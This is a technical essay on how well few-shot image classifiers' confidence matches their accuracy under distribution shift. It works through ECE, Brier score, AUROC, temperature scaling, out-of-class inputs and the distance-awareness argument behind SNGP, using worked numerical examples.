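# Calibration of few-shot classifiers under distribution shift

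## Calibration and few-shot classification in brief

A few-shot classifier learns to distinguish new classes using a handful of labelled examples of each, often five and sometimes one. Standard image classifiers need far more, and for many purposes the labels don't exist. Hu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Pushing the Limits of Simple Pipelines for Few-Shot Learning*, point to rare categories and the cost of annotation. A few-shot classifier also gives each prediction a confidence between 0 and 1, which users tend to read as the chance that the prediction is right. Calibration is how closely that confidence matches how often the predictions are right. Distribution shift means that the inputs a classifier receives in use differ from the ones it learned from.

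Suppose a hospital fits a classifier to five scans of each of five conditions. A later scan comes from a different machine or shows a sixth condition, and the classifier returns one of the five conditions with a confidence of 0.97. That confidence is probably too high, but the right value is less obvious.

### From scores to confidence

For each input, a neural network classifier computes one raw score per class. These scores are called logits, and they can be any real numbers. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. With $N$ classes and logits $z_1, \dots, z_N$, class $j$ gets

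$$p_j = \frac{e^{z_j}}{e^{z_1} + \dots + e^{z_N}}.$$

Five classes with logits 2, 1, 0, 0 and 0 get probabilities of about 0.56, 0.21, 0.08, 0.08 and 0.08. The classifier predicts the class with the highest probability, and that probability, 0.56 here, is its confidence.

The softmax probabilities always sum to one over the available classes, so no probability is left for "none of these". The softmax also discards the overall level of the logits, so subtracting 10 from all five logits leaves the probabilities unchanged. An input that fits one class badly and the other four even worse can therefore be classified with high confidence.

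### Measuring calibration

The definition in common use comes from Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*. Of 100 predictions with confidence 0.8, 80 should be right, and the same should hold at every other level of confidence:

$$P(\text{prediction is right} \mid \text{confidence} = p) = p \quad \text{for all } p.$$

The probability here is taken over a population of inputs, so a classifier is calibrated only with respect to a particular population. If the population changes, the classifier can become miscalibrated even if its weights stay the same.

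No finite test can check the definition at every value of $p$, so researchers sort predictions into bins of similar confidence. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy over those bins, with each bin weighted by its share of the predictions. For $n$ predictions in $M$ bins $B_1, \dots, B_M$,

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|,$$

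where acc is the share of right predictions in the bin and conf is the average confidence there. Take ten invented predictions and two bins, one up to 0.5 and one above it:

| Bin | Confidences | Right | Accuracy | Average confidence | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.5 | 0.30, 0.40, 0.40, 0.50 | 2 of 4 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 to 1 | 0.80, 0.85, 0.90, 0.90, 0.97, 0.98 | 4 of 6 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.23 |

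The ECE is 0.4 × 0.10 + 0.6 × 0.23, or about 0.18. The classifier is slightly underconfident in the lower bin and badly overconfident in the upper one. These errors don't cancel because the formula takes absolute values.

They do cancel if all ten predictions go into a single bin. Average confidence is then 0.70 and accuracy is 0.60, so the ECE drops to 0.10 for the same predictions. The ECE is also unstable on small samples. With two bins, one more correct prediction in the upper bin lowers it from 0.18 to 0.08. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) lists both the dependence on bins and the sensitivity to small test sets as major limitations. A classifier can also have a low ECE without being useful, since random guessing among five equally common classes, with a confidence of 0.2 each time, gives an ECE close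 to zero.

The Brier score, which needs no bins, is the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the true label (1 for the true class, 0 for the rest), averaged over predictions. Its expected value is lowest when the classifier gives the true probabilities. In the softmax example above, the score is 0.25 if the first class is the true one and 1.23 if the third is.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well a score separates inputs that belong to one of the task's classes from inputs that don't. It is the probability that a randomly chosen input that belongs gets a higher score than a randomly chosen input that doesn't, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect separation. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. A classifier with a confidence of 0.99 on every input that belongs and 0.98 on every input that doesn't would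 have a perfect AUROC, despite being far too confident on the inputs that don't belong.

### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling is the standard fix for a classifier that is consistently too confident. It divides all the logits by one fitted number $T$, the temperature, before the softmax. In the five-class example, $T = 2$ lowers the confidence from 0.56 to 0.37, and $T = 0.5$ raises it to 0.84. Every probability approaches $1/N$ as $T$ grows, and the confidence approaches 1 as $T$ shrinks towards zero. The order of the logits stays the same, so the predicted class does too. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, prove that temperature scaling is the only linear adjustment of the logits with this guarantee.

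To fit $T$, a practitioner sets aside a calibration set of labelled examples that the network did not train on and picks the value that minimises the average of $-\log p$ for the true labels. Because $T$ is a single number, fitting it takes little data. On a dataset of 200 bird species, Guo and colleagues measured an ECE of 9.19% before any correction and 1.85% after temperature scaling. Matrix scaling, which applies a fitted matrix of weights to the logits (about 40,000 numbers for 200 classes), raised the ECE to 21.13% because it overfitted the 2,897 calibration images.

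Even fitting a single number can go wrong when the calibration set is tiny. Mattei and Loureiro show that if the classifier makes no mistakes on that set, the fit keeps improving as $T$ shrinks toward 0, where the classifier becomes totally certain. This can easily happen with few-shot data, since a classifier that is right 95% of the time has about a 28% chance of getting 25 independent examples in a row right. One simple safeguard they give is to keep $T$ at 1 or above, so that scaling can only lower confidence.

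Guo and colleagues also assume that the calibration set and the test inputs come from the same distribution. A temperature that works well for inputs near the training data may not work well for inputs far from it.

### One episode from start to finish

Researchers usually test few-shot classifiers on many small, randomly drawn tasks. An $N$-way $K$-shot task has $N$ classes and $K$ labelled examples of each (some papers swap the letters). An episode is one such task together with the inputs used to test the classifier.

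Researchers often draw episodes from miniImageNet, a set of photographs in 100 classes. The usual split has 64 base classes for training or tuning the model, 16 classes for validation, and 20 novel classes used only at test time.

A 5-way 5-shot episode begins with a pretrained network, which turns any image into an embedding, a vector of features. The test program draws five of the 20 novel classes at random, then five labelled images of each. These 25 images are the support set, and they define the task. The program then draws another 15 images from each of the five classes, giving 75 queries, the inputs that the classifier has to label.

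Next comes the classifier itself. In the method of *Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning* (2017), one of the simplest, the five support embeddings of each class are averaged into a single point, the prototype $c_j$. For a query $x$ with embedding $f(x)$, the method measures the distance $d$ to each of the five prototypes and uses the negative distances as logits:

$$p(y = j \mid x) = \frac{e^{-d(f(x),\,c_j)}}{\sum_{i=1}^{5} e^{-d(f(x),\,c_i)}}.$$

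The classifier assigns each new example to the class with the nearest prototype. The network's weights don't change, so the only task-specific information is the five class averages used as prototypes. Other methods train a new final layer on the support set or fine-tune the whole network for a few steps. Hu and colleagues recommend fine-tuning the whole network when the new task looks very different from the old ones.

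Finally, the program compares the 75 predictions with the true labels, discards the classifier and draws the next episode. Hu and colleagues averaged accuracy over 600 episodes per dataset. Measuring calibration requires more episodes, since one episode's 75 predictions spread over 15 bins leave about five in each. Snell and Zemel (2020), in *Bayesian Few-Shot Classification with One-vs-Each Pólya-Gamma Augmented Gaussian Processes*, computed ECE and Brier scores on 3,000 episodes.

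### Far from which data?

"Far from the training data" is ambiguous for a few-shot classifier because up to three sets of data go into building it. The largest is the pretraining data. In one version of the pipeline that Hu and colleagues study, this is ImageNet-1K, well over a million photographs, used without their labels. The second set is the base classes, from which simulated few-shot tasks, called episodes, are drawn to train the network. Hu and colleagues ran 100 rounds of 2,000 episodes each, though some methods skip this stage. The third set is the support set, which contains only 25 images.

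A query can be close to the pretraining data and far from the base classes. For example, the 20 novel classes of miniImageNet come from ImageNet-1K, so a network pretrained on ImageNet-1K has already processed photographs of those classes. They are novel only relative to the base classes. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that using outside data may break the stricter definitions of the few-shot problem.

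Accuracy depends a good deal on how close the new classes are to the base classes. Snell and Zemel tested prototypical networks on 5-way 5-shot tasks with bird species. Accuracy was 75.9% when the base classes were other bird species and 52.2% when they came from miniImageNet. Pretraining data seem to affect calibration too. Across eight image tasks, Roschewitz and colleagues found that classifiers fine-tuned from large pretrained models were consistently better calibrated than classifiers trained from scratch, both on familiar inputs and under shift. Those classifiers had full training sets, so extending the finding to few-shot classifiers is only a reasonable guess.

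A second distinction is between shifted inputs, which belong to one of the task's classes but look different from the training examples, and out-of-class inputs, which belong to none of the classes. *Exploring Covariate and Concept Shift for Detection and Confidence Calibration* (Tian, Shen and colleagues, 2021) illustrates both with a classifier for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. A CIFAR-10 picture with added noise is a shifted input. A picture from CIFAR-100, a dataset in a similar style whose classes don't overlap with those ten, is an out-of-class input. House numbers photographed from the street look different from the training examples and also fall outside the ten classes. Much of the literature calls all of these "out-of-distribution", which hides the important fact that only the noisy picture has a right answer among the ten classes.

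In few-shot classification, whether an input is out-of-class depends on the current episode. A photograph of a lion is an ordinary query in an episode whose five classes include lions and an out-of-class input in an episode whose classes don't. Snell and Zemel added 75 queries from five classes outside the episode to the usual 75 and used AUROC to measure how well the highest logit separated the two groups. They call this task out-of-episode detection; *One Representation to Rule Them All* (2021) uses the term "out-of-support" for the same kind of input.

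Snell and Zemel tested shifted inputs by adding heavy noise or blur to both the queries and the support set. The queries therefore looked very different from the base classes but matched the support set, so the result doesn't show what happens when support images are clean and queries are noisy, as they would be at a hospital with a new scanner.

### Other things called calibration

Some few-shot papers use "calibration" in their titles to mean something other than matching confidence to accuracy. In *Free Lunch for Few-Shot Learning*, Yang, Liu and Xu (2021) calibrate a distribution of features. One or five examples give a poor estimate of a class's mean and spread in the embedding space, so the method borrows statistics from similar base classes. For each support example, it finds the nearest base classes, averages their means with the example's own features, and estimates the covariance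 as the average of theirs plus a constant. It then samples artificial features from the corrected distribution and trains a classifier on both the real and artificial features. Yang and colleagues evaluate the method only by accuracy, which doesn't show whether the classifier's confidence is reliable.

The other usage comes from language models, which can classify text after reading a few labelled examples in their input. In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) found that OpenAI's GPT-3 favoured some labels regardless of the text. After one negative and one positive film review, it gave the meaningless input "N/A" a 61.8% probability of being positive. Their correction divides each label's probability by the probability that label received for such inputs. A review at 60% positive then comes out as negative, because 0.60/0.618 is smaller than 0.40/0.382. Temperature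 scaling, by contrast, never changes the predicted class. Zhao and colleagues note that their goal differs from calibration in the statistical sense.

Recent papers still use "calibration" to mean correcting label bias. *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) extends the correction to labels of more than one token (a word or piece of a word). *TriCalRAG* (2026), a benchmark for tracing faults in computer systems, tests two such corrections under the heading of calibration.

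## What calibration means for inputs outside the training classes

The hospital's classifier may receive a shifted scan, which shows one of the five conditions it was trained on but comes from a new machine, or an out-of-class scan, which shows a sixth condition. "Calibrated under distribution shift" could refer to either case, and a user should want different things from the classifier's confidence in each.

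### Three demands on confidence

Calibration has its ordinary meaning on shifted inputs, such as the scans from the new machine: confidence should match accuracy. If the classifier is right on 60% of those scans, its confidence on them should average 0.6. If the new machine doesn't change accuracy, a classifier whose confidence drops is miscalibrated.

On out-of-class inputs, such as the sixth condition, accuracy is zero, so confidence should be as low as possible.

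The remaining requirement is that the classifier give in-class inputs higher confidence than out-of-class ones, so that the hospital can pick a threshold and send every scan below it to a radiologist. AUROC measures how well confidence separates the two groups.

Researchers often conflate these demands. Tian and colleagues note that work on calibration concentrates on shifted inputs and work on out-of-distribution detection on out-of-class ones, but they motivate both by saying that confidence should fall when the distribution shifts. That reasoning fits out-of-class inputs better than shifted ones. Tian and colleagues also say a detector should flag noisy CIFAR-10 images, although a classifier may label many of them correctly. A user who only wants to catch out-of-class inputs would not want those images flagged.

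An earlier paper, *CSI* (Tack, Mo and colleagues, 2020), also mixes calibration with out-of-distribution detection. It introduced a training method for detecting unfamiliar images, and it defines a well-calibrated classifier as one that has low confidence whenever the input is out-of-distribution or the prediction is wrong. Taken literally, the condition on wrong predictions is stricter than calibration, since a fifth of the predictions with a calibrated confidence of 0.8 are wrong. Elsewhere, *CSI* usefully separates uncertainty among in-distribution inputs, which it measures by ECE, from uncertainty that distinguishes in-distribution inputs from the rest, which it measures by AUROC.

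Research on confidence estimation and research on out-of-distribution detection have stayed fairly separate. Capelli, de Souza Rosa and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Layer Confidence Scoring for Detection of Out-of-Distribution Samples*, write that methods for estimating confidence often fail on out-of-distribution inputs. They add that nobody has explored using detection techniques for confidence estimation. That claim seems too strong, since Tack and colleagues reported measures of both confidence and detection for one method in 2020.

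### One episode, four sets of confidences

The demands can differ widely. For example, a 5-way episode might have 75 in-class queries and 75 out-of-class ones, the mix that Snell and Zemel used for out-of-episode detection. If the classifier labels 60 of the in-class queries (80%) correctly, its overall accuracy is 60 out of 150, or 40%, because it necessarily gets every out-of-class query wrong.

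Suppose four classifiers return these labels and differ only in their confidence. Each classifier spreads its leftover probability evenly over the other four classes. For the Brier score, an out-of-class query has a true value of 0 for all five classes.

| Confidence, in-class | Confidence, out-of-class | ECE, in-class only | ECE, all queries | AUROC | Brier score, all queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
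| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.40 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.28 |
| 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.19 | 0.59 | 1 | 0.68 |

A classifier that assigns a confidence of 0.8 to every query is perfectly calibrated on the in-class queries. When the out-of-class queries are included, all 150 predictions fall in one bin with an accuracy of 0.4, so the ECE is 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4. AUROC is 0.5 because every comparison between an in-class and an out-of-class query is a tie, and ties count as half.

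A classifier that reports a confidence of 0.4 on every query has an ECE of zero on the full set, but its confidence is 0.4 too low on the in-class queries and 0.4 too high on the others. The two errors cancel because all the queries share one bin. The hospital couldn't use this classifier to identify individual suspicious scans.

The classifier that assigns 0.8 to in-class queries and 0.2 to out-of-class ones is the best of the four. It separates the groups perfectly and is calibrated on the queries it can answer. But its ECE is 0.1, so anyone selecting by ECE alone would prefer the classifier that assigns 0.4 to every query. AUROC alone can't distinguish it from the classifier that assigns 0.99 to in-class queries and 0.98 to out-of-class ones, which also separates the groups perfectly. Of the four measures, only the Brier score ranks the 0.8/0.2 classifier ahead of the other three.

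### How common out-of-class inputs are

The 0.4 in the example comes from the mix of queries. To get the general rule, take all the queries that receive a certain confidence. Let $r$ be the share of them that are out-of-class, and let $a$ be the accuracy on the in-class ones. The out-of-class queries contribute no right answers, so

$$P(\text{prediction is right} \mid \text{confidence}) = (1-r)\,a + r \cdot 0 = (1-r)\,a.$$

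A classifier that can only choose among its training classes is wrong on every out-of-class query, so if it is calibrated, its average confidence equals its in-class accuracy multiplied by the fraction of queries that are in-class. With an in-class accuracy of 0.8, the average confidence is 0.72 if a tenth of the queries are out-of-class and 0.4 if half of them are.

The share $r$ belongs to one level of confidence, so it depends on how well the classifier separates the two groups as well as on how common out-of-class inputs are overall. Let $\pi$ be their overall share. If a fraction $q_{\text{out}}$ of out-of-class queries and a fraction $q_{\text{in}}$ of in-class queries receive the confidence in question, Bayes' rule gives

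$$r = \frac{\pi\, q_{\text{out}}}{\pi\, q_{\text{out}} + (1-\pi)\, q_{\text{in}}}.$$

Suppose a classifier trained on five conditions gives its top confidence to 90% of in-class scans and 10% of out-of-class scans, and is right on 80% of the in-class scans in that group. Even if the classifier and the appearance of each kind of scan stay the same, the calibrated top confidence depends on $\pi$, the share of scans that are out of class. It is 0.79 in a clinic that sees almost only the five conditions ($\pi = 0.1$), 0.72 at $\pi = 0.5$, and 0.40 in a general ward where nine scans in ten show something else ($\pi = 0.9$).

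The support set contains no information about $\pi$, the fraction of inputs from outside the training classes, because all 25 of its images come from the five training classes by construction. Adding a hundred more images per class wouldn't change that. A calibration set for temperature scaling usually lacks outside images too, so the fitted temperature is right for $\pi = 0$ at best. Someone has to estimate $\pi$ separately, for instance by checking a sample of the scans the classifier receives in use.

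The mix of in-class and out-of-class queries also affects how to read test results. AUROC doesn't depend on the mix, so it is convenient for comparing detectors but useless for deciding what confidence to report. ECE on a mixed test set does depend on it. If the episode had 25 out-of-class queries instead of 75, overall accuracy would be 0.6, and the classifier that reports 0.8 confidence on every query would have an ECE of 0.2, as would the one that reports 0.4. The second classifier's ECE was 0 on the original episode, so it would rise by 0.2 even though its predictions stayed the same.

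### The floor of 1/N

Confidence is the highest of $N$ probabilities that add up to one, so it can't fall below $1/N$. Any answer to an out-of-class query is wrong, but a classifier that spreads its probability evenly still assigns its answer 20% confidence in the 5-way case and 50% in the 2-way case.

This floor accounts for the entire ECE of 0.1 in the example with confidences of 0.8 and 0.2. In a 2-way episode with the same accuracy and mix, the ECE would be 0.25. The floor also makes the calibrated confidence unattainable when $(1-r)\,a$ is less than $1/N$. With an in-class accuracy of 0.8, this happens for a 5-way classifier when more than three quarters of the queries at some confidence level are out-of-class, and for a 2-way classifier when more than three eighths are. With 100 classes the floor is only 0.01 and hardly matters, so experiments on large label sets can make this problem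 look smaller than it is for few-shot classifiers.

A uniform prediction is still the best a softmax can do for a query known to be out-of-class, even though it isn't calibrated. It gives the lowest Brier score a softmax can achieve on such a query ($1/N$), and it also minimises the worst-case loss over possible labels.

Problems also arise above the floor because ECE uses only the highest probability. The classifier whose highest probability is 0.4 on every query gives the other four classes a total of 0.6, but one of those four is the true class on only 15 of the 150 queries, or 10%. The five probabilities must sum to one, even though the chance that the true class is among the five is only one half.

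A "none of these" option removes the contradiction. The classifier could then give 0.4 to its preferred class, 0.1 to the other four together and 0.5 to "none of these", which would all match the frequencies in the episode. Some methods train an added class for far-away inputs. Adding the option doesn't ensure that the classifier gives the right probabilities, and the 0.5 still depends on the proportion of inputs that belong to none of the classes.

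The classifier could instead be allowed to abstain. A declined query has no confidence attached, so calibration applies only to the queries the classifier accepts. With confidences of 0.8 on in-class queries and 0.2 on out-of-class queries, a threshold of 0.5 declines every out-of-class query, and the ECE on the rest is zero. If some out-of-class queries score above the threshold, the rule $(1-r)\,a$ applies again to the accepted queries.

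### Training for one demand at a time

The demands are separate in principle, but training for one of them might still help with the others in practice. The evidence is mixed.

Tack and colleagues improved both calibration and the detection of unfamiliar images. Their method teaches a network to place images of the same class close together and to treat rotated copies as different classes, using them as stand-ins for unfamiliar images. Compared with standard training on CIFAR-10, the method lowered ECE from 6.44% to 4.40% and raised AUROC for detecting CIFAR-100 images from 85.8% to 90.5%.

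Their comparison method, which groups images by class without the rotated copies, did less well at detection. On a 30-class subset of ImageNet, it lowered ECE from 5.08% to 3.12%, but AUROC fell for five of the eight outside datasets, including a drop from 88.0% to 86.3% on a set of bird photographs. These drops are small and come from a single run, so they only show that better calibration doesn't guarantee better detection.

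Temperature scaling gives a cleaner test because it doesn't change the network. With two classes it can't affect AUROC, since dividing all logits by the same number never changes which of two queries has the higher confidence. With more classes it can reorder some queries, but the gain seems to be slight. *Mitigating Overconfidence in Out-of-Distribution Detection by Capturing Extreme Activations* (2024) reports that temperature scaling improved detection by at most 1% in any experiment, even though it improved calibration on familiar data.

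The most direct comparison is in Huang's doctoral thesis at King's College London, *Foundations of Reliable Inference* (2026). An earlier version appeared as *Calibrating Bayesian Learning via Regularization, Confidence Minimization, and Selective Inference* (2024). Huang trained standard and Bayesian networks for calibration, for detection, or for both, and measured the effect on calibration and detection. The Bayesian networks learn a distribution over weights and average the predictions of 20 networks drawn from it. The familiar data were CIFAR-100 (45,000 training images in 100 classes), and the outside images came from TinyImageNet (200 classes).

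To train for calibration, Huang added a penalty to the usual loss. Write $c_i$ for 1 if training prediction $i$ is right and 0 if it is wrong, and $s_i$ for its confidence. The basic form of the penalty is

$$\Bigl(\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i,j}(c_i - s_i)(c_j - s_j)\,k(s_i, s_j)\Bigr)^{1/2},$$

where $k$ is large when the two confidences are close. If predictions with similar confidence are mostly overconfident, their products are positive and the penalty grows. If the errors go both ways, they cancel. It works much like ECE without the bins. Huang used a weighted version, and set its strength to get the lowest ECE on validation data without losing more than 1.5% in accuracy.

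To train for detection, Huang fine-tuned the networks on 6,000 unlabelled TinyImageNet images with a different penalty,

$$-\sum_{x}\sum_{y}\log p(y \mid x).$$

This pairs every outside image $x$ with every possible label $y$. The term for each image is smallest when the prediction is uniform, so training pushes confidence on those images towards its lowest possible value.

Huang measured detection by comparing the distribution of confidence on CIFAR-100 test images with the distribution on 4,000 other TinyImageNet images. The measure is $\tfrac{1}{2}(1 + \text{TV})$, where TV, the total variation distance, is half the area between the two curves. The measure is 0.5 when the curves coincide and 1 when they don't overlap. Unlike AUROC, it ignores which set of images gets higher confidence, so a classifier that was always more confident on outside images would score 1 on this measure and 0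 on AUROC. Here the difference was in the desired direction, since confidence was low on the outside images after training for detection.

The calibration penalty reduced ECE by more than 20% for the standard network and by 50% for the Bayesian one, but it did not help detect outside images. For the Bayesian network in particular, detection did not reliably improve as ECE fell. The penalty on outside images raised the detection measure to nearly 1 for both kinds of network, with or without the calibration penalty.

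Huang motivates detection by the principle that a well-calibrated predictor should be uncertain on out-of-distribution inputs. The negative half of the experiment's result is more informative because it suggests that this uncertainty doesn't arise by itself. A penalty computed only on CIFAR-100 images doesn't constrain the network's outputs on other inputs.

The near-perfect detection deserves more caution because the outside images for training and testing both came from TinyImageNet, so the networks may have learned what that dataset looks like and little about unfamiliar images in general. They may also have had an even easier cue, artefacts from faulty resizing. Tack and colleagues had found such artefacts in a commonly used resized ImageNet test set, where they make the images easy to detect from simple statistics. On their corrected replacement, the AUROC of their own method was 92.4%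 instead of 96.2%. Huang's outside images match the faulty set in the number of images and classes, so they may be the same images.

In a second set of experiments, with CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, training for detection damaged performance on familiar images, most of all for the standard network with the calibration penalty. Huang's remedy was to let the model abstain, using a small selector network to decide when. The selector receives the confidence and four measures of how far the input lies from the training data, and accepts the input if it predicts that confidence will match accuracy. It can therefore accept a prediction with a confidence of 0.3, provided that such predictions are right about 30% of the time. On CIFAR-100, the Bayesian network with both penalties and a selector beat the version without the calibration penalty on accuracy, ECE and detection, but only when the selector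 rejected more than half of the familiar images. On CIFAR-10, which was easier, accuracy was around 99% and detection was again nearly perfect with 70% of the familiar images accepted.

None of these were few-shot classifiers, and the method would be hard to apply to one. Huang trained the selector on 5,000 labelled validation images, while a 5-way 5-shot task has only 25. Images from outside the task's classes are easier to find, because the base classes could provide them. But a network trained to give low confidence on lions would presumably do badly when the next episode includes lions among its five classes, so this training would have to be repeated for every task.

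## The argument that confidence should fall away from the data

Huang needed a separate penalty to make networks less confident on outside images. Anyone who adds such a penalty needs a reason to think low confidence is right for those inputs. There is a reason when an input belongs to none of the classes, because every answer is wrong, but the classifier may well label a shifted input correctly.

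*Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2020) gives an argument meant to cover any input far from the training data. *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (Liu, Padhy and colleagues, 2022) expands the argument and adds proofs. Both papers use it to motivate SNGP, a method that makes a neural network's confidence depend on an input's distance from the training data.

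### From ignorance to a worst case

One of their examples is a chatbot that answers questions about the weather. Its users can type anything, but its training data contain only weather questions. Liu and colleagues therefore divide all possible inputs into a training domain, which the data came from, and everything else. If $w(x)$ is the probability that input $x$ lies in the domain, the true label probabilities are a mixture:

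$$p^*(y \mid x) = w(x)\,p^*_{\text{in}}(y \mid x) + (1 - w(x))\,p^*_{\text{out}}(y \mid x).$$

A classifier can learn $p^*_{\text{in}}$ from the data, but it learns nothing about $p^*_{\text{out}}$, even from infinitely many weather questions. The argument includes no assumption that the two are similar, so the label probabilities outside the domain could be anything.

The argument also relies on strictly proper scores to evaluate predictions. The expected value of such a score is lowest only when the predicted probabilities are the true ones. Examples are the Brier score and the log score, $-\log p$, where $p$ is the predicted probability of the true label. ECE is unsuitable because even random guessing can score perfectly on it.

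Nobody can minimise the expected score over all inputs, because it depends on the unknown $p^*_{\text{out}}$. The authors' answer is to minimise the worst case. They describe a game in which the classifier chooses its predictions and nature then chooses the outside label probabilities that hurt it most. The solution they give for $N$ classes is

$$p(y \mid x) = w(x)\,p_{\text{in}}(y \mid x) + (1 - w(x))\,\frac{1}{N},$$

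where $p_{\text{in}}$ is the prediction learned from the data. Well inside the domain, the classifier keeps its learned prediction. Well outside, it gives every class the same probability. With five classes, a learned confidence of 0.9 and $w = 0.5$, the confidence comes out at 0.55.

### Why a uniform prediction is safest

The result rests on a lemma: where the classifier knows nothing about the label, the uniform prediction has the smallest worst-case loss. For the Brier score, a few lines are enough to prove it. If the true class is $k$, the loss is

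$$(1 - p_k)^2 + \sum_{j \neq k} p_j^2 = 1 + \sum_{j} p_j^2 - 2p_k.$$

The loss is largest when the true class is the one given the smallest probability. For the Brier score with $N$ classes, this worst-case loss is $1 + \sum_i p_i^2 - 2\min_i p_i$. The sum of squares is at least $1/N$ and the smallest probability is at most $1/N$, so the worst-case loss is at least $1 + 1/N - 2/N = 1 - 1/N$. Only the uniform prediction attains this bound. For the log score, the worst-case loss is $-\log \min_i p_i$, which is also lowest for the uniform prediction because the smallest probability is then at its maximum of $1/N$.

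Liu and colleagues prove the lemma for a wider family, the Bregman scores, using a theorem of Grünwald and Dawid. Under mild conditions, the prediction with the best worst-case score is the one with the highest entropy, or the most evenly spread. The lemma doesn't hold for ECE, under which infinitely many predictions can tie for best.

In a five-class task, the uniform prediction has a Brier loss of 0.80 whichever class is correct. A prediction of 0.9 on one class and 0.025 on each of the others has a loss of 0.0125 if it is right and 1.7625 if it is wrong. Its worst-case loss is more than twice that of the uniform prediction, but its average loss is lower when it is right more than 55% of the time.

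If a classifier spreads its remaining probability evenly over the other classes, its break-even accuracy against a uniform prediction is halfway between its confidence and $1/N$. A badly overconfident classifier can therefore still beat a uniform prediction. A classifier that reports 0.9 and is right 60% of the time has an average loss of 0.71. Reporting 0.6 would reduce that to 0.60. The log score is slightly harsher, with a break-even accuracy of 58% at a confidence of 0.9.

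The lemma assumes that every input has a true label among the $N$ classes. This doesn't fit the chatbot, because a question about football has no weather label. For such an out-of-class input, a uniform prediction gives the lowest Brier loss a softmax can reach, even without the worst-case premise. That premise matters only for shifted inputs that do belong to one of the classes, which the classifier could label correctly.

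The argument also has a problem at intermediate values of $w$. The proof minimises the loss separately inside and outside the domain, so it covers a classifier that is told which side an input is on. If the classifier isn't told and has to give one prediction for both cases, an adversary would choose outside labels from the classes that have low probability in the learned prediction. In the example with $w = 0.5$, the confidence that minimises the worst-case loss is then 0.45. The formula's 0.55 is correct if all five labels are equally likely outside the domain, which is an assumption about the average case.

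### What "necessary" means

The formula uses the probability that an input lies in the domain and doesn't mention distance. Liu and colleagues bring distance in by definition. A classifier has distance awareness if some summary $u(x)$ of its uncertainty, such as the entropy of its prediction, satisfies

$$u(x) = v\bigl(d(x)\bigr), \qquad d(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x'}\bigl[d_X(x, x')\bigr],$$

where $v$ is a monotonic function, $d_X$ is a suitable measure of distance and the average runs over inputs $x'$ from the training domain. The 2020 version averages the squared distance.

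Both papers call distance awareness a necessary condition for the best worst-case predictions. An appendix to the 2022 paper argues that if the domain probability $w(x)$ were unnecessary, the formula for the unique optimum wouldn't contain it even when someone supplied it. This supports the claim that a worst-case-optimal classifier has to use $w(x)$. The step from $w(x)$ to distance rests on a more informal argument, that a model needs some notion of how far an input is from the training data to judge whether it belongs to the domain. This is plausible, but the papers don't prove it.

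Taken literally, distance awareness can't be a necessary condition, because the optimal predictor can violate it. Suppose two weather questions are equally far from the training data, but one is clear and the other could mean either of two things. The optimal predictor might be 95% confident about the clear question and 50% confident about the ambiguous one, so neither its confidence nor its entropy would be a function of distance. *Uncertainty Estimation by Density Aware Evidential Deep Learning* (Yoon and Kim, 2024) describes distance awareness as a "beneficial condition", which seems closer to what the argument establishes.

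Liu and colleagues treat distance from the data and distance from the decision boundary, where the predicted class changes, as equally important sources of uncertainty. They recommend boundary distance for finding ambiguous inputs when test and training data have the same distribution, and distance from the data for guarding against the worst case under shift. Their own method combines the two, so a user who sees a confidence of 0.5 can't tell which one caused it. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) center their criticism of confidence-based detectors on this distinction between being unsure which class an input belongs to and being unsure whether it belongs to any of them.

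The averaging in the definition also causes a problem. Suppose the training data form two tight clusters of equal size on a line, at −10 and +10. The average squared distance to the data is 100 at the empty midpoint and 200 at either cluster. If a classifier followed the 2020 definition and its uncertainty rose with this distance, it would be more confident in the gap than on its own training examples. Without the square, the average distance is 10 at all three points, so the classifier would be equally confident at each.

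*Distance-Aware Error for Spline Networks* (2025) and *Draining Fictitious Knots* (2026) instead use the distance to the closest training point. Both papers are about spline networks, which predict numbers from smoothly joined curves. On the line, that distance is 0 at each cluster and 10 at the midpoint, which is surely what Liu and colleagues had in mind. The Gaussian process, which they cite as a classic example, is also uncertain in the gap.

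### When the shift does no harm

Labels outside the training distribution are usually not the worst case for a classifier. In a footnote, Liu and colleagues call their uniform prediction conservative and say it assumes that the outside labels are always as far as possible from the prediction and that the classes all differ in meaning. Their example is a cancer model applied to a different cancer that needs completely different treatment. They concede that an outside class can resemble an inside one. CIFAR-100 contains pickup trucks and CIFAR-10 contains trucks, so it is reasonable for a CIFAR-10 classifier to favor "truck" when shown a pickup. They accept that a non-uniform prediction makes sense in such cases, but leave them out of their analysis.

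Their own results on shifted inputs are far from the worst case. They tested a standard network on CIFAR-10 images with 15 types of corruption, such as noise and blur, at five levels of intensity. Accuracy fell from 95.8% to 79.0% and ECE rose from 0.029 to 0.153. But a uniform prediction over ten classes has a confidence of 0.1, which is 0.69 below the accuracy on the corrupted images. On corrupted CIFAR-100 images, accuracy was 55.0% and ECE was 0.258, while the confidence of a uniform prediction would have been 0.54 too low. In both cases, predicting uniformly would have produced a much larger calibration error than the network's overconfidence did.

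A shift can leave accuracy unchanged, for instance if a hospital's new machine only produces brighter scans. A classifier that was calibrated before such a shift would become underconfident if its confidence dropped.

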